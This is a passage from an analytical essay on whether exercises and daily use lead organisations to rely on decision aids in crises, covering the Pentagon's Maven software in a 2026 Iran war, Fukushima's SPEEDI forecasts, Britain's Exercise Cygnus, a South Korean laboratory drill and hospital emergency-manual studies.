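The most senior orders came too late to explain Maven's growth. On 9 March 2026, nine days into the war, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg told officials to turn it into a formal programme with stable funding by the end of September. The software already had at least 50,000 users by then. In DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), Probasco said it had grown "because people like it".

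The Marine Corps later widened access by opening Maven to all its commands in October 2026 (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Access does not guarantee use, and unnamed sources in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) cautioned that the Pentagon had disclosed little about progress beyond "fragmented deployments".

Commanders closer to the users probably had more influence. Moore called Kurilla "in many ways, the power user" of Central Command's software. A staff officer whose general looks at the live map has a good reason to keep it up to date, even without an order. Something similar happened at Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo around the world. General Randall Reed took charge there in October 2024, and he and the operations directorate pushed the command to adopt Maven, according to Defense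 Daily's *Maven Makes Its Way Into U.S. Transportation Command* (2025).

Staff may stop using a tool when the person who championed it leaves. Moore wanted to avoid a "cult of personality" and had the exercises written into Central Command's formal calendar so that they would continue without her. The precaution, or the staff's habit of using the software, seems to have worked. Admiral Brad Cooper had succeeded Kurilla by the time of the Iran war, and the staff kept using the software.

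People used Maven partly out of habit and partly because they had fewer alternatives. It has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, according to the Pentagon's AI chief in Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. People under pressure may well fall back on familiar tools, but fewer of the older ones remained. DefenseScoop reports that soldiers in the 82nd Airborne Division also use applications built in Maven for routine work, such as keeping track of personnel, equipment and property.

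Familiarity gained from daily use can go out of date, though. Maven's language tools ran on Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. According to CSIS, a 2026 dispute over the terms of use led the Pentagon to require its suppliers to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court. A replacement model could make different mistakes even if the screen looked the same. Users would then have to relearn when to distrust the tool, which might take a long time in ordinary work.

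Nobody has compared units that exercised with Maven with similar units that only received it, so dividing the credit between exercises and daily use is partly guesswork. Judging by the sequence of events, exercises mattered most at the start, when the software was poor and few people knew it. Kurilla and Reed then brought Maven to large headquarters, where daily work kept people in practice. An organisation that buys a finished tool and gives its staff a reason to use it every day could probably manage with fewer exercises than the 18th Airborne Corps held. The Marine commands that gained access in October might eventually make the comparison possible, if someone keeps records.

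### Tools built after the war had started

Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, told senators in May 2026 that necessity had driven his command to invent a new tool. On the first day of the war, his people realised that Reaper drones and other aircraft were in danger over Iran. A small team of specialists used existing AI tools to build a system that passed highly classified intelligence to crews at a lower classification. *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports that this took 20 to 30 minutes by hand and two or three seconds with the new system. Conley credited the system with saving many aircraft over 60 days, but he gave no number.

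If his account is right, it refutes the claim that nobody uses an aid in a crisis without having rehearsed with it. It also weakens the milder claim that people won't use an unrehearsed aid in the first hours, since the tool was in use from the first day. But the aircrews had little to learn, because they received intelligence in their cockpits as before, only much sooner. AI specialists whom the command already employed did the unfamiliar work.

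Transportation Command's experience was similar on a larger scale. Its data scientists and engineers had worked in a separate building and received requests by email. When the war began, the command's leaders moved them onto the operations centre floor and told the staff there to bring them problems. Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, wanted a first working version of each tool within 24 hours. Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that the team produced roughly 33 apps in two weeks.

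One app read the many State Department cables coming in and summarised those likely to affect the command's work, such as ones about access to bases or permission to fly over a country. Another gave Reed a summary of the previous day. According to Samuelson, the general could ask each morning what had happened in the last 24 hours and have an answer in about 15 seconds. Four or five people used to spend hours preparing that summary.

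Much of what the new apps depended on already existed. The specialists built them inside Maven, which their analysis centre had been the first part of the command to use. The software could already combine data, host new apps and share them securely, and Reed had been promoting it since before the war. In DefenseScoop (2026), he said that the disruption was helping the command to expand its use of real-time data and AI displays. Necessity seems to have sped up adoption, but the slow work was largely complete by then.

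Reed's morning summary is a rare reported case of a principal consulting an AI tool directly. He only had to ask a question in plain English about events that had already happened, and he did not have to decide how much to trust a forecast.

People have also used familiar tools in unfamiliar crises, which bears on whether practice in one setting carries over to another. When Hurricane Helene hit the south-eastern United States in 2024, the US military used Maven for hurricane relief for the first time, to show which roads had closed and which areas still needed supplies. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military deploys Maven Smart System for Hurricane Helene disaster response* reports that officials declined to give specific measures of success, so the episode shows only that people will take a known tool into a new kind of emergency.

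The Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) operates a map of power cuts called EAGLE-I. During the same hurricane, its staff noticed that responders were familiar enough with the login and menus that they no longer needed lessons in using the map. They asked instead how to interpret the data and what to do when it conflicted with reports from the field.

These accounts come mostly from officials describing their own programmes, and nobody has listed the tools that commands tried and dropped. Samuelson said that some of the prototypes were still in use months later, which implies that others were not. The record of adoption under pressure looks much more mixed once it includes the software that operators disconnected in Somalia and the tools that Central Command's staff rejected in October 2023. A ministry with no specialists on staff, and no common system for them to build on, should expect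 worse results than Transportation Command's.

### Heavy use in a war without victory

Nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) collects criticism of AI's role in the war. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued that the military had used the software mainly to generate as many potential targets as possible. He said the systems did not address whether more strikes would bring success, and that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted.

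The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* cites Cooper's view that the campaign achieved its military objectives in less than forty days by degrading Iran's ability to project power. Cooper and Feldstein may both be right, since a campaign can meet its military objectives without settling the conflict. The lack of a settlement also doesn't prove that Maven's advice was bad, because the same leaders might have fought the same war without it.

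The criticism about errors is more direct. On the first day, a strike destroyed a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor reports that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, while *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) puts the dead at more than 170, mostly students. US officials have told reporters that American forces were responsible. Press accounts have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so Maven's part in the mistake remains uncertain. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on preventing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. Without that check, a military cannot know whether its tools are making things better or worse.

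Judged by use alone, Maven did very well in Iran. Staff asked it about targets, aircraft and cargo all day long. But people can use a tool often and still make bad decisions, and they may not use it for the decision that matters most. A handful of principals had to judge whether the bombing would achieve its purpose, and none of the officials who have praised the software describes anyone using a decision aid to do so.

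Daily use alone gives staff little practice with rare decisions. Routine work makes them fluent in the questions it raises, but a head of government may face the decision to start or end a war only once in a career. If an epistemic AI tool is meant to help with decisions like that, somebody has to create occasions to ask it about them beforehand.

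## The case that exercises reassure organisations without preparing them

Organisations can use exercises to reassure others as well as to prepare for a crisis. A minister can tell parliament that the government has rehearsed for a pandemic, and a power company can tell its neighbours that it holds a drill every year. Sceptics think this reassurance is often an exercise's main result.

The argument owes most to the sociologist Lee Clarke, whose *Mission Improbable* examines how governments and companies prepare for reactor meltdowns, huge oil spills and nuclear attacks. Clarke called many of their plans "fantasy documents" because they had no chance of working but served as symbols of control. One of his examples, retold in a review by Guillén (2001), is the US Postal Service's plan for nuclear war, which laid out who would replace dead managers and what transport would be available. In the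 early 1980s, members of a congressional committee asked who would be left to write letters or pay bills.

Clarke argues that organisations plan for unfamiliar disasters by adapting plans that worked for familiar ones. An electricity company understands storms because it regularly repairs its lines after them, but it has almost no experience of a meltdown, so it adapts its storm plan. This makes a danger that nobody can estimate look like a manageable risk. The people at the top need not be deceiving anyone, since regulators, courts, local governments and protest groups also help shape such plans.

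Clarke wrote about plans, but his argument also applies to exercises. An exercise can serve as evidence that a plan works, and organisers who choose a scenario the plan can handle will get that evidence. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, applied Clarke's idea to the "lessons learned" reports that follow disasters, arguing that they often exist to prove that somebody in authority has done something.

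Guillén complained that Clarke wavered over how much harm fantasy documents do. In some passages, Clarke says they change nothing because daily work carries on as before. Towards the end of the book, he says they make matters worse because people who believe in a plan become less vigilant and put less effort into prevention. Guillén suspected that the second view was right, but it is much harder to prove. An inquiry can often establish that an exercise was useless by showing that nobody did anything differently afterwards. To show that it did harm, somebody has to find a precaution that people would have taken if the exercise had not reassured them. Clarke also accepted that realistic planning had reduced the damage in several disasters, so he was not arguing against all preparation.

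### Japan's unused radiation forecasts

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear plant, and its reactors lost their cooling. Japan had a decision aid for this kind of accident, the System for Prediction of Environmental Emergency Dose Information (SPEEDI). It forecast where the wind would carry radioactive material, and the government expected it to help plan evacuations. The government ordered people to leave without using it, according to the *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011) by the Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations.

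Missing data were part of the problem. SPEEDI was supposed to receive figures from the plant on how much radioactivity was escaping. According to *Emergency Response Measures Primarily Implemented outside the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station*, a chapter of the Investigation Committee's final report, the plant's owner, TEPCO, installed a relay device for this link in November 2010 and found that the cable was too short to reach the backup power supply. Nobody had fixed this by March, so the device stopped when the earthquake cut the power. A longer cable would probably not have saved the link for long, because the backup battery could run down after about two hours and the government's own data line also failed that afternoon.

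SPEEDI could still run without those figures. Its operators assumed that the plant was releasing one becquerel an hour, a tiny notional amount, and calculated every hour where the wind would take it. The resulting maps couldn't show how large a dose people would receive, but they could show which direction to avoid. The operators sent the maps to the relevant agencies, which set them aside because they did not show real doses. None of the agencies used them to discuss evacuation.

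Responsibility for SPEEDI was also unclear. The emergency plan relied on a local headquarters about 5 km from the plant, but its building had no air filters and the staff had to abandon it. Ministers and TEPCO executives then made the decisions on the fifth floor of the prime minister's office, while the officials meant to coordinate information sat in the basement and could hardly follow what was happening upstairs. The Investigation Committee found no evidence that anybody from the science ministry, which was responsible for SPEEDI, was in the fifth-floor room. At a meeting on 16 March, the chief cabinet secretary divided the work on radiation measurements among several agencies, but nobody said whether that work included SPEEDI's forecasts.

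Of the three causes, missing data explains the least, since usable maps existed from the first day. The agencies' distrust of maps without doses and the confusion over who should act explain more. The committee added a simpler reason, that neither the government's headquarters nor the nuclear safety agency thought to give SPEEDI's results to the public. Similarly, the flood director first had to remember that her model existed.

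The committee thought that the government might have drawn the same evacuation zones even with the maps, which on the first night consistently predicted that the wind would blow out to sea. Better information would have mattered more for the routes people took. In *Without SPEEDI, residents fled in direction of radiation*, Kazushige Takahashi describes learning that the evacuation orders had sent his family the way the radiation was spreading. A survey of evacuees summarised in World Nuclear News' *Fukushima evacuees failed by information flow* found that most had to move at least four times after the first order. Many had gone to places that the government later added to the evacuation zone.

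Japan's government held a national nuclear drill every year. Prime Minister Naoto Kan headed the one in October 2010, although he could have done so without looking at a SPEEDI map. The annual script included a step in which the prime minister delegated part of his authority to the local headquarters so that it could give orders quickly. According to the Investigation Committee's *Wrap-up and Recommendations*, officials from the nuclear safety agency drafted the delegation document on 11 March 2011 and took it with them when their minister went to see Kan at about 17:42. They missed the chance to ask for his approval and did not go back for it, although the local headquarters repeatedly asked what had happened. The local headquarters eventually acted as if it had the authority.

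The committee could not fully explain the lapse. It suggested that the officials were working in chaos and may not have understood that getting the approval was their job. The script may have contributed to that misunderstanding, because in a scripted drill the approval arrives as planned and nobody has to work out whom to chase for it.

The failed handover weakens the case for rehearsal, since officials missed a step that the government had included in its drill every year, but other events at Fukushima support it. After the tsunami, the operators of reactor 1, who had never used one of its emergency cooling systems, assumed that the system was working when its valves were closed or nearly closed. The committee concluded that neither the operators nor the emergency centres at the plant and head office understood the system well enough, and that the mistake delayed pumping water into the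 reactor. A realistic simulation might have prevented this mistake. Japan has since based drills on the accident, and the International House of Japan (2026) reports that these have deepened cooperation among the emergency services, though problems remain.

### Exercise Cygnus and the lessons nobody finished

The British case involves a much larger exercise, Exercise Cygnus, in which more than 950 people took part over three days in October 2016. It centred on four simulated meetings of the government's crisis committee. The scenario was the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause between 200,000 and 400,000 extra deaths. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) recounts the exercise's conclusion that the country's plans and resources could not cope with a severe pandemic.

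One of its detailed findings is that participants relied on what their organisations remembered of the 2009 swine flu pandemic and did not turn to the plans, which were the decision aids the exercise was partly meant to test. Swine flu had turned out much milder than the government had expected, so it was a poor guide to the emergency in the scenario. The finding fits Klein's theory that people act first on experience. It also suggests that people will practise managing without a plan if an exercise doesn't require them to open it.

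A ministerial committee discussed the results in February 2017. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, nobody at the meeting referred to the main conclusion. The ministers asked officials to consider whether people without essential jobs should stay at home, to plan for several kinds of pandemic, and to look at more radical ways of slowing transmission. Officials set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board the next month, but its work plan left out all three requests. The ministerial committee never met again. The board was supposed to finish by early 2018, but it fell behind and held no meetings between November 2018 and November 2019. Many of the people who should have been doing the work were preparing for a possible no-deal departure from the European Union, under the name Operation Yellowhammer. In June 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, 14 of the exercise's 22 lessons were still incomplete.

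Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the inquiry that officials had informed him about Cygnus and the board, and that he "found that reassuring" because there was a structure with resources to deal with the problem. This is probably the closest any of these cases comes to Clarke's claim that preparation can do harm. But the follow-up reassured Hancock, not the exercise itself, which had reported that the country was unprepared. It is also uncertain what he would have done without the board. Birkland's account, in which the response to a warning gives the impression that someone has dealt with it, fits Britain better than Clarke's original account.

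Eight months before Cygnus, health officials had held Exercise Alice, about an outbreak of MERS, a deadly coronavirus disease. In the scenario, three patients became 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had handled its 2015 outbreak and discussed quarantine in hotels. They agreed on 12 actions, including a test that laboratories could scale up, a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone. Officials partly completed some of them but finished neither the briefing paper nor the work on quarantine. The association that represents local councils did not learn of Alice until autumn 2022.

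Acting on every lesson from Cygnus would still have left large gaps. Before 2020, no exercise in any of the four UK nations had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. Cygnus began in week seven of the scenario, so participants could not practise stopping the virus early. Only 8 of the 42 local resilience forums, the partnerships that coordinate emergency services and councils in each area, took part. The organisers had chosen influenza, the disease for which Britain had a strategy, and nobody asked how the country would stop a new disease that spread as widely as influenza and was as dangerous as MERS.

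Officials made some progress after Cygnus, completing a draft emergency bill and some of the work on managing large numbers of deaths. Oliver Dowden, then a Cabinet Office minister, argued that Yellowhammer had left the government "match fit" for Covid-19 because it had recruited about 15,000 extra staff who could move to other work. The government had also learned more about its supply chains. Dowden had reason to defend the decision to divert people from pandemic planning, but he may have been partly right. If so, Britain got some of its preparation from real work on a different problem, which fits the daily-use view better than either of the others.

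The inquiry wrote that exercises and their reports had become "an end in themselves". It still recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, with outside experts challenging the design. Governments should publish their findings within three months and an action plan within six, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. Plans and deadlines may not be enough, since the readiness board had both. But publication would let people outside government see when deadlines are missed. Hospitals, councils and care homes could not press for changes they did not know about.

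The United States had less time to act on its warning. Between January and August 2019 the federal health department ran Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises simulating an influenza pandemic that began in China. A draft report that October said agencies were unsure who was in charge and states struggled to get equipment. Covid-19 appeared about two months later. Even a diligent government could not have fixed much in that time, so the American case is weaker evidence of complacency than the British one.

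### South Korea's laboratory exercise

The strongest evidence against the sceptics comes from a much smaller event, a tabletop exercise about an unknown pneumonia that 22 people from South Korea's disease control agency held on 17 December 2019. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020) describe the scenario in *2019 Tabletop Exercise for Laboratory Diagnosis and Analyses of Unknown Disease Outbreaks*. A Korean family of four comes home from a holiday in China and Hong Kong. The father and grandfather die, a nurse and several colleagues fall ill, and the hospital can't find the cause.

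The exercise let the agency's laboratory team work through a decision aid that it had been developing since April 2018, a procedure for identifying an unknown disease. Staff first assign the illness to one of five groups by its symptoms, such as respiratory or haemorrhagic. They then test for a list of known germs that cause such symptoms, to rule them out. If every test is negative, they try to grow the germ and read its genetic code. In the exercise, each division had a card describing its task, and the group followed the case until the invented results pointed to a new coronavirus. Participants concluded that the agency needed a test that could detect any coronavirus, whether it came from humans or animals.

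The real outbreak in the Chinese city of Wuhan became public two weeks later. Kim, Kang and colleagues describe the laboratory's response in *Early Laboratory Preparedness of the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency*. On 3 January 2020 the laboratory decided to use the procedure for respiratory diseases on any suspected case. It also prepared the general coronavirus test because of the reports from China and the recent exercise. The first suspected patient, on 7 January, tested negative for all 34 germs on the list. On 19 January the laboratory tested a woman from Wuhan whom quarantine staff had found at Incheon airport. Her general coronavirus test was positive, and sequencing matched the new virus. The agency confirmed South Korea's first case the next day, 34 days after the exercise.

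The laboratory therefore used two things connected with the exercise, the diagnostic procedure and the general coronavirus test. The procedure was older than the exercise, which only gave people practice with it. The test came more clearly from the exercise, but the exercise may have brought it forward by only a few days. A competent laboratory that mainly suspected a new coronavirus would probably have thought of such a test anyway, and scientists had already published methods for one. The laboratory also needed the genome that China released on 12 January to identify the virus. Thailand reported a case on 13 January, so the Korean exercise was not essential for catching the virus early.

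The exercise probably helped in the first few weeks, but the reforms South Korea made after its 2015 MERS outbreak did more in the months that followed. Some accounts give the exercise much more credit, including RNZ's *South Korean emergency exercise led to faster Covid-19 response* (2020), a Reuters story which reports that it played a key role in slowing the epidemic through aggressive testing. But mass testing used a different test, which the agency adapted from a method that the World Health Organization had shared in January. By 9 March, 118 institutions could together carry out about 20,000 tests a day. That capacity depended on private laboratories and on fast approval of commercial kits, which South Korea had arranged after MERS.

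Lee Sang-won, one of the experts who led the exercise, told Reuters it was "blind luck" that the scenario came true. Choosing a coronavirus was still sensible, because Lee and his colleagues had noticed that influenza and coronaviruses had caused most of the trouble in the previous 20 years. If a new influenza virus had arrived instead, the coronavirus test would have been useless, but the procedure for ruling out known germs would still have applied.

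Agency staff wrote both papers about the exercise, so they were judging their own work, and they finished the papers after the outcome was known. The dates are more convincing than the praise, because they show that the people who found a gap filled it within three weeks.

They could do so because a laboratory can prepare a new test without asking parliament for money or persuading another ministry. Several of the lessons from Cygnus concerned social care, hospital capacity and the management of deaths, each of which involved many organisations and a large budget. The contrast between the two countries may therefore have as much to do with the size of the tasks as with the quality of the exercises.

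### What evaluations measure

Few exercises are tested so soon by a real emergency. Evaluators usually have to rely on what they can measure on the day, and the easiest thing to measure is how participants feel. *Influenza outbreak management tabletop exercise for congregate living settings* is a typical example. It describes an exercise that two infection-control teams in Toronto ran in October 2022 for staff of care homes and similar residences. Before and after the exercise, participants rated their agreement with 12 statements about their knowledge and preparedness, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

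Suppose a care-home manager rates her agreement with a statement such as "I am prepared for an outbreak" at 3 before an exercise and 4 afterwards. She may have learned the rules for declaring an outbreak, as advocates of exercises would hope, or a pleasant afternoon with helpful colleagues may have made her more optimistic, as sceptics predict. The rating is the same in both cases. To distinguish them, researchers could compare how long participating homes and similar non-participating homes took to report their first influenza cases the following winter.

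Other evaluations look at changes in the organisation. *Use of a pathogen X tabletop exercise* (2025) reports that a research network used participants' comments to revise its framework for studying new outbreaks. The spokesperson's office at South Korea's disease control agency held an exercise on communicating with the public, in which a "red team" looked for weaknesses and the organisers aimed to produce a list of improvements. *Implementation of Risk Communication Tabletop Exercise and Areas for Improvement* explains that staff received the scenarios two weeks in advance. This gave them time to check their procedures, but it meant the exercise could not show how they would cope with a surprise.

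A revised framework is better evidence than a high rating because outsiders can inspect the change. But it is still a document, and Cygnus produced many documents. The best measure is what people do in later emergencies. Researchers can study this most easily in hospitals, where crises are common enough to count.

### Sorting the cases

The cases differ in what people practised, who practised it and what they fixed before the real emergency.

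| Exercise | What people practised | Who took part | What changed before the emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's annual nuclear drill | A scripted response, including the transfer of authority | Government agencies, with the prime minister heading the 2010 drill | The data link for SPEEDI and the missing air filters remained unrepaired |
| Exercise Alice, UK | Discussion of testing, isolation and quarantine for a small outbreak | Health officials, but no local government | Officials partly completed some of the 12 actions |
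| Exercise Cygnus, UK | Crisis meetings late in an influenza pandemic | More than 950 people, but only 8 of 42 local forums | 8 of the 22 lessons were complete by June 2020 |
| South Korea's laboratory exercise | The procedure for identifying an unknown disease | The team that later used the procedure | The team added a general coronavirus test |

The Japanese faults in the last column were found outside drills. TEPCO's installers found the short cable, and another ministry warned the nuclear safety agency about the air filters in February 2009. The faults belong in the comparison because years of drills did not lead anyone to repair them.

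South Korea is the only case in which the future users of a decision aid practised with it and also fixed the shortcomings they found. Four famous cases can't establish that this combination made the difference. The Korean team also had an easier task and a recent epidemic to learn from, and the real outbreak came within weeks of the exercise, before anyone had time to forget it or change jobs.

The cases support the sceptics most strongly on what happens after an exercise. British officials identified and recorded serious weaknesses, then left most of them unaddressed for more than three years. The cases provide less evidence on whether hands-on practice makes people use a decision aid. Cygnus and Alice consisted largely of meetings and discussions, so they did not test this. Japan's transfer of authority failed despite being rehearsed, but it was paperwork that needed a signature, and practising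 it could not have taught anyone to read a radiation map.

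## Whether practice raises the use of aids in real emergencies

Operating rooms come closest to a real test of whether practice makes people use a decision aid. Many hospitals have adopted similar emergency manuals, but some introduced them with simulations and others with little more than a lecture.

The manuals help teams that use them. In a randomised trial, 17 operating-room teams from three hospitals worked through 106 simulated crises. They missed 6% of life-saving steps when they used checklists and 23% when they worked from memory, and every team did better with the checklists. The anaesthetist Jeffrey Huang (2017) writes in *New Ways Explored to Promote Emergency Manual Simulation Training in China* that results like this are one reason hospitals have taken up the manuals.

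The trial could not show whether a team would use a manual unprompted, because the researchers decided which crises each team would manage with one. People's approval of the manuals doesn't show whether they would use them either. In the trial, 97% of participants said they would want the checklist used if they were the patient. Alidina, Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues (2018) asked staff at American hospitals and outpatient surgical centres a similar question in *Factors associated with the use of cognitive aids in operating room crises*. About 90% said they would want it used, whether or not their own colleagues regularly used one.

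### How often teams open the manual

The closest thing to a measured use rate comes from two large academic medical centres that had trained their staff to use manuals. Researchers interviewed 53 anaesthesia professionals there about crises between October 2014 and May 2016 to which a manual applied. Teams had used the manual in 37 of 69 crises (54%, 95% confidence interval 41% to 66%).

The interviewees also described the 32 crises in which nobody used the manual. Ten were over too quickly. In four, the team took every key action without it. In the other 18, the interviewees recognised that the team had left out or delayed something important, so more than half of the non-uses were probably missed opportunities. Excluding the ten brief crises as unsuitable for a manual raises the use rate to 37 out of 59, or 63%. These figures depend on what people remembered and were willing to admit, and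 the study had no untrained hospital for comparison.

Another hospital relied less on memory by asking about the manual at the end of every anaesthetic case. *Emergency manual peri-crisis use six years following implementation* (2023) covers 75,000 cases in three periods of about six months each. When a patient had a cardiac arrest or needed resuscitation, staff used the manual in 7 of 13 cases just after its introduction, 8 of 20 a year later and 7 of 13 six years later. The total is 22 of 46, or 48%, close to the figure from the interviews. It includes some cases in which staff looked at the manual before or after the crisis, so the rate during the crisis itself may be lower.

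Other studies count clinicians instead of crises, which gives very different results. In the six months after a large academic institution introduced its manual, 67% of clinicians used it in some way, 24.1% used it in caring for a patient, and 9.2% used it during a critical event. Stanford hung manuals in all its operating rooms in 2012 and trained staff to use them. Within 15 months, 19 anaesthesia residents, or 45% of those who answered a survey, had used one in a real critical event (*Emergency Manual Uses During Actual Critical Events and Changes in Safety Culture*, 2016). In both the 9.2% and 45% figures, clinicians who never faced a crisis count as non-users, so the 9.2% is compatible with clinicians using the manual in half of crises.

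### Lectures and laminated cards in Chicago

The University of Chicago's anaesthesia department got a much less encouraging result. Clebone, Klock and colleagues surveyed its clinicians in 2016 and again in 2017 (*Why are critical event checklists not always used in the perioperative setting?*, 2025). Between the surveys, the department put laminated crisis cards in the top drawer of every anaesthesia machine and marked each drawer with a red-bordered sticker. It also gave a lecture to all its members, offered open monthly lectures, and posted large copies of the cards in a common area. The lectures explained how thinking deteriorates under pressure and described cases in which the aids had helped, but the programme included no practice with the cards.

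Before practice, clinicians reported using an aid in 12 of 180 recent critical events (7%). Afterwards, they reported using one in 15 of 155 (10%). Chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about three times in ten.

The reasons clinicians gave for not using an aid did change.

| Reason for not using an aid | Before (185 reasons) | After (149 reasons) |
|---|---|---|
| Had none to hand or forgot about it | 50 | 17 |
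| Knew what to do, or thought it wouldn't help | 60 | 57 |
| Somebody else was running the response | 25 | 13 |
| Had no time | 14 | 19 |
| Used an aid in another way, such as from memory | 15 | 16 |
| Gave no reason | 21 | 27 |

Use hardly rose, even though the cards and lectures dealt fairly well with the flood director's first two obstacles, remembering the aid and finding it. A doctor who feels sure of the treatment has no reason to open even a clearly labelled drawer. Some of those doctors were no doubt right, but at the two centres where researchers interviewed staff, people who had gone without the manual reported an omission or delay more than four times as often as a complete response.

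Instruction without practice also led to little checklist use in Toronto. Siddiqui, Ng and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of Critical Event Checklists on Anaesthetist Performance*, randomly assigned 25 senior trainees to learn about a set of checklists from a lecture or from an online module with the same content. The trainees then handled 78 simulated emergencies involving children. They used a checklist in 20% of emergencies after the lecture and 16% after the module, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Siddiqui and colleagues suggested testing a simulation-based introduction next, which is the comparison needed to tell whether practice raises use.

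Checklist use varied far more with the type of emergency than with the type of instruction. Trainees used a checklist in 13 of 29 emergencies with a specific diagnosis, such as a severe allergic reaction. They used one in only 1 of 49 emergencies that presented as a general problem, such as low oxygen, although checklists existed for those problems too.

This makes it risky to compare hospitals that counted different crises. In Chicago, about 40% of the recorded reasons for non-use concerned low blood pressure, low oxygen or an unexpectedly difficult airway, for which the department had made no cards. If all 27 reported uses were in the remaining crises, about 210 in total, the Chicago rate would be roughly 13%. That is still only a quarter of the rate at the two centres with trained staff.

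Hands-on practice may account for some of the remaining gap, but the sites differed in too many other ways to say how much. The two centres had a history of using manuals, while Chicago had little, and Chicago's second survey began within weeks of the last lectures. Leaders' attitudes may also have differed. Clinicians in Chicago were recalling events from the previous three to six months, so two people could report the same crisis.

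There is some direct evidence that practice changes what staff intend to do. *Emergency manual implementation* (Goldhaber-Fiebert, Lei and colleagues, 2015) describes nine 50-minute sessions for 126 operating-room staff, mostly nurses and surgical technologists, who tried the manual in simulated crises. Afterwards, participants rated themselves as more familiar with the manual and more likely to use it in a real crisis. However, they gave both their "before" and "after" ratings at the end. Good intentions can also be far from actual use, as shown by the 90% of staff who would want a manual used on them.

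A trial could randomly assign hospitals to lectures or simulations and then count how often staff opened the manual in real crises. None of these studies did that, probably because it would require so many crises. Researchers would need about 340 suitable crises to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the use rate from 35% to 50%. The hospital that asked about the manual after every case recorded 46 cardiac arrests or resuscitations in about 18 months, so it would need 11 years on its own. Ten similar hospitals could finish in a little over one year, or somewhat longer after allowing for colleagues influencing one another.

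### Simulations and competitions in China

The figures that seem to support practice most strongly come from Chinese hospitals. Doctors there translated three American manuals, and anaesthetists downloaded 125,000 copies within six months. About a year later, Huang, Wu and colleagues surveyed nine hospitals that had held both group study sessions and simulations (*Use Of Emergency Manuals During Actual Critical Events In China*, 2018). More than 70% of respondents said they had used a manual in at least one critical event in the past six months, and 69% had taken part in a simulation with other professions.

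Use of the manual rose closely in line with simulation training. A linear fit explained about 90% of the variation in use (R² = 0.896), compared with 52% for private or group study of the manual. On this evidence, practising with a manual predicts its use much better than studying it does.

A correlation that tight almost certainly comes from comparing the nine hospitals rather than individual anaesthetists, so it could arise even if the people who used the manual at each hospital were not the ones who had practised. A department head who organises simulations probably also encourages staff to open the manual, and nine hospitals are too few to reliably separate the effect of the simulations from that of the encouragement. All nine had held simulations, so the survey included no hospital that had relied on reading alone.

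In a competition in the city of Zhongshan, each hospital wrote a crisis scenario, rehearsed it with the Stanford manual and sent in a video. Seven teams performed in a final before judges. Huang explains that the organisers hoped to encourage joint training, which hospitals had been slow to adopt because of scheduling conflicts and a shortage of instructors. *Simulation Competition Enhances Emergency Manual Uses During Actual Critical Events* (Huang, Parus and colleagues, 2018) compares surveys from two of the hospitals, taken before the competition and a year after it.

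The share of anaesthetists who had used a manual in a crisis during the past year rose from 67% to 85% overall. It rose from 13 of 19 to 15 of 19 at one hospital, and from 17 of 26 to 26 of 29 at the other. The share who had studied the manual did not rise, which the researchers took as a sign that the competition was responsible.

That conclusion is too strong. The study had no comparison hospitals, only a handful of staff competed, and Huang had helped to judge the event. The rise is statistically significant by the test the researchers used, but with a common correction for small samples, the probability of a gap that large by chance is about 6%. The two surveys may also have covered different periods. The earlier one appears to be the nine-hospital survey, which covered the previous six months according to its own summary, but the competition paper labels both sets of answers as covering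 a year. If the first survey did cover six months, the later respondents had twice as long to use a manual, which could explain the whole increase.

A larger Chinese survey shows that people can use a manual without rehearsing first. *Free Emergency Manual Books Improve Actual Clinical Use During Crisis in China* (Huang, Hoang and colleagues, 2019) reports 818 responses from a social network of more than 100,000 anaesthetists. Half of the respondents had applied for and received a free printed manual.

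| | Received a free manual (410) | Did not (408) |
|---|---|---|
| Had taken part in simulation training | 196 | 100 |
| Had used a manual in a real crisis | 289 | 137 |

In the first group, 289 people had used a manual but only 196 had any simulation training, so at least 93 must have used one without that training. The same subtraction gives at least 37 in the second group, for a total of at least 130 of the 426 users, or nearly a third. Unless a great many of them misreported, people can use a checklist in a real crisis without having rehearsed. Most respondents had at least read the manual, though, so these people were not seeing it for the first time.

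The survey can't show that free books lead to use, because the anaesthetists who applied for them were presumably keener from the start. Respondents could choose several reasons from a list to explain why they had not used a manual in a crisis. Most (74%) chose a lack of training programmes, about 35% chose the view that doctors must remember the protocols, and 12% chose worry that colleagues might disapprove. A lack of training is easier to give as a reason than embarrassment, so the 12% may be too low.

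### Eight steps and a supportive boss

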